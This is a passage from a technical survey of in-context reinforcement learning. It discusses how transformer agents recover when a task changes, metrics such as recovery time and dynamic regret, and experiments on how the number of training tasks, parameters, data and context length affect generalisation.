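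| Compression loss | The summary leaves out the evidence of the change | Good average return, but the agent misses rare changes | Add the raw steps from around the change to the summary |

They ran no experiments of their own, so the table is a guide to where to look for failures. We still don't know how often each one occurs in trained models.

The bandit gives a numerical example of context inertia. After 50, 100 or 200 old pulls of A, the learner that averages everything needs 50, 100 or 200 new pulls, respectively, to bring its estimate down to 0.5. The learner with a 20-pull window needs 10 each time. A tester can plot recovery time against the length of the old record, and a rising line means that old evidence is slowing the model's recovery.

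Compressing the history can hide the same swap. Twenty pulls after the swap, a summary that stores only totals shows about 164 rewards in 220 pulls, an average of 0.75, so the arm still looks good. A separate count of the last 20 pulls, with about 4 rewards, would have revealed the swap.

Retrieval systems such as RA-DT seem especially vulnerable to a change of task because they rank their matches partly by return. When the goal of a dark room moves, every stored high-return episode comes from the old goal until the agent finds the new one, so the ranking would favour misleading episodes.

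An agent can also make the opposite error and forget too much. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (2021) gives the example of someone who learns to walk on crutches after an accident and later returns to a normal gait. In a dark room whose goal alternates between two cells, an agent that remembers both can check the other cell as soon as the reward disappears, which takes one episode, while an agent that erased its record has to search the room again, which can take four episodes.

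A more direct test puts old and new evidence side by side. In the dark room, the tester gives the model one episode in which the agent stepped on the new goal, and measures its return. Then the tester adds five near-perfect episodes from the old goal and measures again. Run and Ding call the difference stale-context sensitivity:

$$S_{\text{stale}}=J(\text{valid context})-J(\text{valid context plus stale context})$$

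If the new goal is five steps from the start, a model that sorts the evidence correctly earns 16 both times, so $S_{\text{stale}}$ is 0. A model that goes back to the old cell and stays there earns 0 the second time, so $S_{\text{stale}}$ is 16. The old episodes should be good, because a model can easily ignore weak ones. The first context also needs neutral padding to match the length of the second, because otherwise the test can't separate the effect of stale evidence from the effect of a longer input.

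Unlike in the swapped-record control, the right answer is also in the context here, and the question is whether the model prefers it.

### Measuring the fall and the recovery

The adaptation gain works well on fixed tasks but can mislead once the task changes. An agent that earns 0.8 before the swap and 0.8 again by the end has a gain of 0, whether it took 10 pulls or 200 to recover. A fixed policy that always pulls B has a gain of 0.6 without learning anything, because the swap raised B's reward.

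Average return hides the speed of recovery, just as it hides improvement on a fixed task. The tester needs a curve aligned on the moment of change and averaged over many runs, plus a number for how long the recovery takes. Run and Ding propose

$$T_{\text{rec}}=\min\Big\{k\ge 0:\ \frac1w\sum_{i=0}^{w-1}J^{\pi_\theta}_{\tau+k+i}\ \ge\ \alpha\,\frac1w\sum_{i=0}^{w-1}J^{\pi^\ast}_{\tau+k+i}\Big\},$$

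where the change happens at time $\tau$, $J^{\pi_\theta}$ and $J^{\pi^\ast}$ are the returns of the model and of an expert that knows the current task, $w$ is a smoothing window and $\alpha$ is the share of the expert's return that counts as recovered. With $w=20$ and $\alpha=0.9$, the bandit agent has to average 0.72. The slow learner gets there after 198 pulls and the 20-pull window after 8. On a single run, though, an agent that has fully recovered still averages below 0.72 in about one window in five, so the tester should average the curves over runs before applying the formula.

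Recovery time doesn't measure how much reward the agent loses while recovering. Dynamic regret includes that loss by adding up, over the whole test, the gap in reward between the agent and the expert that always knows the current task. In the bandit, dynamic regret is 120 for the slow learner and 6 for the quick one.

That expert knows what the new task is, which no learner could know at once. A fairer reference is a learner told only that the task has changed. The tester can easily create one by clearing the model's context at the moment of change and letting it continue. If the model recovers from a moved goal in 4 episodes with a cleared context and in 30 with its full record, stale evidence delays its recovery by 26 episodes. If it takes 30 either way, it searches badly, and the remedies for stalled exploration apply. Clearing the context doesn't always help, because after a renumbering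 of the moves it also removes the record of where the goal is, and the model has to find it again.

The test must keep the old evidence in the context. If the system resets the context when the task changes, the test measures how fast the model learns a new task, not whether it can discount evidence from the old one. If the environment clearly signals the change, a good score may only show that the model can read the signal. Run and Ding recommend labeling every such test with what changes, how the change unfolds and how visible it is. The bandit above would be labeled "reward, abrupt, partly observable".

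### What the experiments show so far

Few controlled tests examine how frozen sequence models handle a task switch. Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, ran one of the clearest, using linear bandits. In each round the agent chooses among ten actions, each described by 32 numbers. The expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights hidden from the agent. The baselines were two standard algorithms, LinUCB and Thompson sampling, each run alone and combined with MASTER. MASTER runs copies of a learning algorithm on windows of several lengths and restarts when the rewards no longer fit earlier ones.

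In the milder setting, rewards lay between 0 and 1 for most of 1,000 rounds but between 3 and 4 in rounds 50 to 100 and 350 to 400. The training data contained no such jumps. This is a weak test of stale evidence if the jump raises the rewards of all ten actions together, because the best action stays the same and an agent that ignores the change loses little.

The harsher setting multiplied every reward by $\cos(2\pi bt)$, where $t$ is the round. Whenever the cosine changes sign, the best action becomes the worst, so old evidence misleads the agent. In 200 rounds, this happens 7 times with $b = 0.018$ and 10 times with $b = 0.025$, the two test values. The transformer had trained on four other values, from 0.005 to 0.02.

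The transformer's cumulative regret was comparable to that of the baselines in these tests and sometimes lower, which is encouraging, particularly against MASTER, which was built for changing tasks. But the main text gives no figures for how far reward fell after a change or how many rounds the recovery took. Every training record in the harsher setting followed the same formula and started at the same point in the cycle, so the transformer could learn the shape of the change in advance, whereas the baselines had to discover it. For $b=0.025$, the closest training schedule would be half a cycle out of step by round 100, so the model probably used its record to some extent rather than just replaying that schedule. A swap at a random moment would be a cleaner test.

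Chen and colleagues also proved that a transformer can imitate windows and restarts closely enough to reach a dynamic regret of order

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{JT},\ \Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt T\big\},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $J$ is one more than the number of changes and $\Delta$ is the total size of the changes. LinUCB alone can have regret proportional to $T$. With one swap in 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt{JT}$ is about 141, which is little over so long a test. With a change every 100 rounds, it is about $T/10$, so the guaranteed loss per round no longer shrinks as the test gets longer.

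The guarantee requires on the order of $T^3\log T$ training records, which is about 7 billion for 1,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. The experiment with 1,000 rounds used 100,000, so the theorem shows that such a model is possible but doesn't explain the experimental result.

Xu, Li and Ren (2024), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift Via Performing Lifelong In-Context Learning*, trained a variant of the transformer to predict a distribution over optimal policies from its record. The frozen model then acts by posterior sampling. It clearly outperformed standard meta-reinforcement learning methods, with both sparse and dense rewards, when the test tasks lay outside the training distribution. This result concerns unfamiliar tasks and, despite the word "lifelong" in the title, does not estimate how far return falls, or how fast it recovers, when a task changes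 after the agent has learned it.

Run and Ding point to an ICLR 2026 submission on continual in-context reinforcement learning as the most direct source of recovery measurements, but they describe benchmark reporting in the area as fragmented. There is even less evidence on switches in dynamics or in the meaning of actions than on switches in rewards. Headless-AD, for instance, can handle new action sets, but its tests did not change the set while the old actions were still in the context.

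### Training on records that contain a change

Run and Ding suggest checking whether the training data contains cases in which useful context becomes invalid, and whether the training target rewards the model for changing its behaviour when that happens. The check applies to each context window separately, because a dataset can cover a million tasks without ever putting two of them in the same window. A model trained on such a dataset gets no training in discounting old evidence when the task changes.

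A designer who knows the optimal actions can fix this in DPT by training on contexts that hold episodes from before and after a change, with the optimal action for the current task as the label. AD needs more care because the model copies its source algorithm, and an ordinary agent trained to walk to one goal may take hundreds of episodes to unlearn that behavior. It is better to train AD on a source algorithm that restarts when its rewards collapse, as MASTER does.

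The changes in training should come at random times, because if the change always comes at the halfway point, the model can learn to count steps. Some records should go back to an earlier task, to discourage over-forgetting, and some should contain no change. The tester can then compare the model on fixed tasks with one trained without changes. Any return it loses there comes from being too ready to discount evidence that is still valid.

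## What more tasks, data, parameters and context buy

After a failed test, a designer can repair the training data, for instance by including records that contain a change, or scale up in the hope that this fixes the failure. Scaling up can mean using more tasks or kinds of task, more transitions per task, more parameters, or a longer context. These usually increase together. From the first Vintix to Vintix II, for example, the data grew 3.2-fold and the model tripled in size, to more than one parameter per training transition.

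All four can raise a training score without making the model a better learner:

| What grows | Result that proves little | Result that would show better learning |
|---|---|---|
| Number and variety of tasks | A good average over the training tasks | Higher adaptation gain on unseen tasks, with total transitions fixed |
| Transitions per task | Lower training loss | Higher adaptation gain on unseen tasks, with the same training tasks |
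| Parameters | More training tasks solved | Higher adaptation gain on unseen tasks, with the same data |
| Context length | Higher return in longer tests | A return that falls when the tester removes the older part of the record |

### How AnyMDP makes tasks hard to explore

The clearest evidence on the number of tasks comes from AnyMDP, the generator behind OmniRL. Each task is a table of at most 128 states and five actions, with a probability for every next state and a reward for every transition. Tables filled in at random tend to be easy, because a random player soon visits every state. Wang, Shao and colleagues therefore arrange the states in a hidden order and limit how far a single step can go along it. A random player tends to drift backwards, while the valuable states lie at the far end. They prove that the share of time a random player spends in state $j$ satisfies

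$$C_1\,\epsilon^{\,j-b}<p(s_j)<C_2\,(1-\delta)^{\,j-b}$$

for every state beyond position $b$. Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants, $\epsilon$ is the minimum probability of moving forward, and $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. The far states are therefore exponentially hard to reach by chance, but never impossible.

Suppose one action in five moves the player forward one state and the other four move it back one. An agent that acts at random then visits each state a quarter as often as the one before it, so it visits a state ten places further along about once for every million visits to the earlier state. An agent that knows the right actions covers the same distance in ten steps.

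The average reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ has three parts:

$$r^{s}(s')+r^{sa}(s,a)+v(s)-v(s')$$

The first term of the reward rises along the hidden order, and the second is a random amount for each action. The last two terms come from random numbers attached to the states. Along any path, these two terms add up to the starting state's number minus the ending state's number, so they make individual rewards confusing but hardly affect which route is best. The generator also rejects tasks in which the optimal player would spend nearly all its time in a few states.

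### Transfer to tasks outside the generator

The main training set has 512,000 tasks with 16 to 128 states each and one record of 12,000 steps per task, about 6 billion steps in all. OmniRL itself is small, with 43.6 million parameters. Wang, Shao and colleagues compared it with Q-learning and PPO, both tuned for the tasks under test. They also trained a second copy of OmniRL on Garnet, an older generator of random tables that has no hidden order. These are normalised scores, with the steps each learner needed to come within 1% of its best in brackets:

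| Test task | Q-learning | PPO | OmniRL trained on AnyMDP | OmniRL trained on Garnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyMDP, 16 states | 92% (297,000) | 91% (476,000) | 95% (2,000) | 48% (1,600) |
| AnyMDP, 128 states | 73% (1.8 million) | 49% (1.3 million) | 80% (36,300) | 32% (9,000) |
| Garnet, 16 states | 99% (241,000) | 97% (57,000) | 86% (8,200) | 99% (10,800) |
| Frozen Lake (slippery) | 96% (208,000) | 96% (73,600) | 80% (7,700) | 31% (11,800) |
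| Pendulum (discretised, normal gravity) | 90% (2.0 million) | 98% (186,000) | 73% (33,000) | 0% |
| Dark room, 10 by 10 | 89% (31,100) | 92% (15,700) | 92% (2,800) | 76% (20,800) |

Frozen Lake, the pendulum and the dark room are not among the AnyMDP training tasks, so OmniRL passes a harder test of generalization than reaching new goals in a familiar room. It learns far faster than the two conventional algorithms, but its performance often levels off lower. On the slippery version of Frozen Lake, an agent that can take 200,000 steps would do better with Q-learning.

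Garnet can also generate an unlimited number of different tables, but the copy trained on it scored zero on the pendulum. An unlimited supply of tasks is therefore not enough if they vary in the wrong way.

Two details make the transfer less impressive. Each score is the best a learner reached within 10,000 episodes, which favours noisy learners. Wang, Shao and colleagues also rewrote the rewards for several test tasks, for instance by adding a penalty of 1 for falling into a hole on the frozen lake, and they report that such changes matter for OmniRL to work. Part of the adaptation therefore came from people who understood those tasks. The method also works only on discrete tasks, and *ICR-RL* stresses this limit along with the need for massive pretraining.

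### From recognising tasks to learning them

To isolate the number of tasks, Wang, Shao and colleagues built four datasets of 128,000 records each, all from tasks with 16 states. The records came from 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 128,000 distinct tasks. Their measure is the fraction by which the prediction loss falls as the context grows,

$$d_t=1-\frac{\mathcal L_t}{\mathcal L_0},$$

where $\mathcal L_t$ is the loss after $t$ steps of context.

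| Distinct training tasks | Best $d_t$ on unseen tasks | Steps to reach 80%, training tasks | Steps to reach 80%, unseen tasks | Training iteration with the best unseen result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.9% | 880 | Not reached | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 38.0% | Not reached | Not reached | 14,000 |
| 10,000 | 84.4% | 2,400 | 3,900 | 72,000 |
| 128,000 | At least 84.8% | 5,200 | 5,100 | 80,000 or later |

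With 100 training tasks, the model relies on task recognition, meaning it quickly identifies which one it faces but gets little from its context when the task is new. With 10,000, it does nearly as well on new tasks as on training tasks, so it has mostly moved to task learning, although it is still faster on the training tasks. With 128,000, it is no longer faster on them.

Longer training does not make up for a lack of task variety. With 10,000 tasks or fewer, results on unseen tasks eventually got worse while results on training tasks kept improving. Choosing the final checkpoint by training loss would therefore favour memorisation over generalisation.

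The figures measure the model's predictions on data collected by other policies, not the returns it earns when it acts, so they don't capture errors that build up over its own actions. They place the threshold only roughly, between 1,000 and 10,000 tasks.

An earlier experiment on supervised learning found a similar threshold for the number of tasks. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made new tasks from a set of handwritten digits by scrambling the images with a random matrix and shuffling the labels. A transformer saw labelled examples from one task and had to label the next image. When trained on few tasks, it memorised them all; with more, it used the examples to identify which training task it was seeing; and with at least 8,192, it could learn new tasks. These included tasks built from pictures of clothing.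 *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift from memorising to generalising in several other kinds of prediction task.

The agreement between 8,192 and 10,000 is probably a coincidence. AD learned new goals in a dark room of 9 by 9 cells, which allows only 81 tasks. Nikulin and colleagues put the requirement for the key-and-door version at around 2,000 goal combinations, about 30% of the 6,561 possible. In AnyMDP, 16 states with five actions each allow $5^{16}$ (about 150 billion) policies, so 10,000 tasks cover almost none of them. The number of tasks needed depends on how much the tasks have in common and how easily the model can memorise them.

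The range of training tasks matters separately from their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* reports that in its linear regression experiments, the coverage threshold at which transformers generalised in every direction stayed near 120 degrees whatever the number of dimensions. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of variety in a grid world where agents combine objects to make a goal object. Varying the room layouts, the objects or the order of steps reduced the drop in success when the tasks changed, but only varying the order of steps also made later training improve performance on the old tasks. The agents' weights kept changing, so the result concerns ordinary training rather than in-context learning. It still suggests varying the structure of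 the solution before the layouts and objects.

### Whether broader learners must be slower

In the AnyMDP experiment, models that generalised more broadly took longer to adapt. Wang, Shao and colleagues conclude that developers should judge models by their performance late in a long context instead of after a few episodes. Part of this trade-off holds for any family of tasks, because a learner with fewer possibilities to rule out should finish sooner. Picking one task out of 100 equally likely ones takes 6.6 bits of information, and picking one out of 128,000 takes 17. Working out the best action in all 16 states takes 37 bits if each state's best action is independent of the others.

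The size of the effect probably depends a lot on the tables. In AnyMDP, finding the right action in one state reveals little about the right action in another. In a dark room, finding the reward once is enough to determine the best move in every cell, so a learner that already knows how the moves work adapts quickly however many goals it trained on. OmniRL doesn't know how the moves work, and it took about 845 steps to get near its best score in a 6 by 6 dark room. An agent that understood the moves could search all 36 cells in about 35 steps.

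DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) also did better with more training tasks. It is a transformer trained by reinforcement learning in a simulated 3D world, where tasks share their physics but differ in terrain, goals and rules. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares training on 200 million tasks with training on 25 billion. The larger pool gave higher test scores, although the agent had at most 13 episodes to adapt to each test task. The comparison can't show what happens near the threshold, because even 200 million tasks are probably far too many to memorise.

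Even the AnyMDP results support a narrower claim than they seem to. Most of the slowdown appears on training tasks, where it reflects the loss of a shortcut. Only two models reached 80% on unseen tasks, after 3,900 and 5,100 steps, and a difference between two models is weak evidence for a general rule. On the 16-state Garnet tasks, the AnyMDP-trained copy of OmniRL peaked sooner than the specialist, but at a lower score.

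Repeating the experiment in XLand-MiniGrid with 100 to 100,000 rule trees, while holding the number of transitions fixed, would settle the matter. Until then, testers should allow for slow learners, because a model that needs 5,100 steps to get most of its benefit looks poor in a test of twenty 100-step episodes, which total only 2,000 steps.

### Parameters

AdA also provides the best evidence that larger models adapt better to tasks absent from training. Scores rose with model size from 6 million to 265 million transformer parameters. The gain was larger with more episodes, and larger at the 20th percentile of test tasks than at the median, so size helped most on the tasks where the agent was weak.

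Large models gained more than small ones from the bigger task pool, which suggests that they overfit the smaller pool. When trained from scratch, the 265-million-parameter model did much worse than one with 23 million parameters. It overtook the smaller model only after first imitating a small trained agent for 4 billion frames.

More recent work varies model size with the data fixed but rarely tests in-context learning. In *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models*, Kulak (2026) trained transformers with 32, 70, 308 and 736 million parameters to predict a fully trained agent's action at every step, using 9.3 billion transitions from about 3,000 environments. Results improved up to 308 million parameters and then seemed to level off, though the largest model trained with a smaller batch, which makes the comparison less clear.

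The measure was the share of training environments in which the model reached 80% of the reference agent's score, averaged over two runs of ten episodes each. A larger model could raise that share by memorising more policies, and Kulak leaves open whether the model learns transferable strategies. Adding held-out environments and comparing the first episode with the tenth would make this a study of in-context reinforcement learning.

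Whether a larger model performs better also depends on its training objective. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents that compress a few past transitions into a description of the task. Agents that learned this description jointly with a model of the environment generally improved with size, though small ones did worse than the baselines in some environments. The test tasks resembled the training tasks, so these results are also weak evidence about new kinds of tasks. In the kitchens with unknown partners, increasing model size and training time together left the adaptation curves flat.

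In some constructed transformers, each layer performs one update of the value estimates, so extra layers allow more updates. *One for All* (2026) varied the number of layers and the number of transitions in context from 2 to 32, and argues that good estimates need enough of both. In the simplified transformers of Wang, Chandra and Zhang, models with 5, 10 and 60 layers converged to the same pattern of weights, and the error on unseen tasks fell as the context grew.

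Kirsch and colleagues found that state size, meaning how many numbers a model can carry from one input to the next, predicted learning better than parameter count did. After 100 examples, a transformer with four layers and keys of 64 numbers holds 25,600 numbers in its keys alone, while a recurrent network with 512 hidden units carries only 512 numbers, however many parameters it has. On scrambled digits, their transformer labelled 74% of images correctly after 99 examples, compared with 25% for the recurrent network.

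### Transitions and context

More transitions per task help least when there are too few tasks or the training targets are wrong. XLand-100B has about 3.9 million transitions per task, compared with 12,000 in OmniRL's main training set, yet on XLand-100B AD made only modest gains and DPT showed no learning. The tasks and training methods differ too much for this comparison to prove anything by itself. But Tarasov and colleagues matched AD's result on the trivial dataset with 1% of the data by changing the objective, so in that case a better target could replace most of the extra transitions.

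Extra transitions are worth having when they show something new, such as recovery from bad states or play by a different kind of policy.

A longer context helps only if training requires the model to use it. When DeepMind gave AdA a longer memory but trained it on the same number of episodes per task, results did not improve. Raising the maximum number of training episodes per task from 6 to 24 helped even without more memory, and doing both helped most. The agent then kept improving over tests longer than 30 minutes, whereas before it had stopped adapting after 13 episodes.

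OmniRL's loss started to rise only after about 80,000 steps, nearly seven times its training length of 12,000. Wang, Shao and colleagues added a training stage with records of 512,000 steps to extend its range.

*From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026) trained transformers for in-context Q-learning with several context lengths, each on 20.48 million tasks. Under a fixed budget of 20,000 interactions, longer windows did not consistently improve control. The paper cautions that the effect of training length is confounded with how often the model updates its estimates during the test. In the main comparison, an ordinary Q-learning algorithm with a well-chosen learning rate scored higher than the transformers, which is a good reason to include one as a baseline.

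### Too little varied data, or the wrong objective and architecture

Some researchers attribute most failures to having too few training tasks. Polubarov and colleagues partly attributed the first Vintix's poor results on new tasks to its having only 87 training tasks, noting that even work on toy problems had used far more. Nikulin and colleagues call for tens of thousands. The AnyMDP experiment supports this view most strongly, because only the number of distinct tasks changed and the best result on unseen tasks rose from 17.9% to at least 84.8%.

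This position is hard to reconcile with the results on XLand-100B, where DPT failed despite 28,876 tasks, apparently because it had no memory of the current episode. It also doesn't explain why value-based objectives roughly doubled AD's final return on the same data.

The other view attributes these failures to the objective or the architecture. Evidence for it includes the value-based results and METTA, which updates its memory during the test. Najar and colleagues report that METTA's success rate on Meta-World task families absent from training was up to about 40 percentage points higher than that of the other agents, all trained on the same tasks. *ICR-RL* takes the idea furthest by dropping reinforcement learning tasks from pretraining and reusing a general regression model inside a hand-written algorithm.

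Differences in architecture and objective don't explain the AnyMDP result well, since both stayed the same. Nor do they explain the kitchen results, where neither a recurrent network nor a return-maximising objective produced adaptation. METTA's lead is also hard to credit to its updating memory, since switching off the updates made little difference on ML10.

The evidence best fits the view that the objective and architecture determine whether a model can learn from its record at all, and how fast, while the variety of tasks determines whether what it learns works on anything new. If so, more tasks will not help a model that cannot learn from its record, and a better objective will not make up for too few kinds of task.

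More variety also makes training harder. In Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, the loss stayed almost flat for about 35,000 steps before learning began, and for longer with more tasks. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) argues instead that diversity speeds up training, because the model first learns what the tasks share and then learns the rest quickly. The results may differ because Kirsch and colleagues' scrambled-digit tasks share little that a model can learn early. They shortened the flat stretch with larger batches, and removed it by using the same label order for part of every batch. A long flat loss is therefore a reason to try these changes before cutting the number of tasks.

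### Spending a budget

The test that failed should decide what to buy:

| What the tests show | Spend first on | Little use until that is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No learning even on training tasks, whatever the context holds | Data that hide the task and include failures, or a different objective | All four kinds of scale |
| Learning on training tasks, none on new ones of the same kind | More distinct tasks, with fewer transitions for each | Parameters |
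| Learning on new goals, none on new kinds of task | New kinds of task | More goals for the old ones |
| Success with a demonstration, failure from a cold start | Training that rewards or teaches exploration | Parameters and longer context |
| Good play after the source algorithm's record, poor play after its own | Records by varied policies and by the model itself | More records from the same policy |
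| Useful evidence drops out of the window | Longer context, with training episodes that fill it | More tasks that fit the old window |
| Poor play on training tasks even with expert demonstrations | Parameters, perhaps starting from a small trained model | Longer context |

If two rows seem to apply, four smaller training runs can distinguish between them. In each run, the designer halves one quantity and leaves the other three unchanged. When the number of tasks is halved, each task gets twice as many transitions, so the total amount of data stays the same. None of these runs should need more compute than the original. The best candidate for doubling is the quantity whose halving most reduces performance on the failed test.

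A designer learns little from halving the number of tasks if the original number was already too small for the model to generalize. In the AnyMDP experiment, a model trained on 500 tasks would probably have failed on unseen tasks much as the one trained on 1,000 did, and a designer might have concluded that the number of tasks didn't matter. If every run scores poorly on unseen tasks, the designer should try ten times as many tasks, with proportionally fewer transitions for each, before ruling out the number of tasks as the cause.
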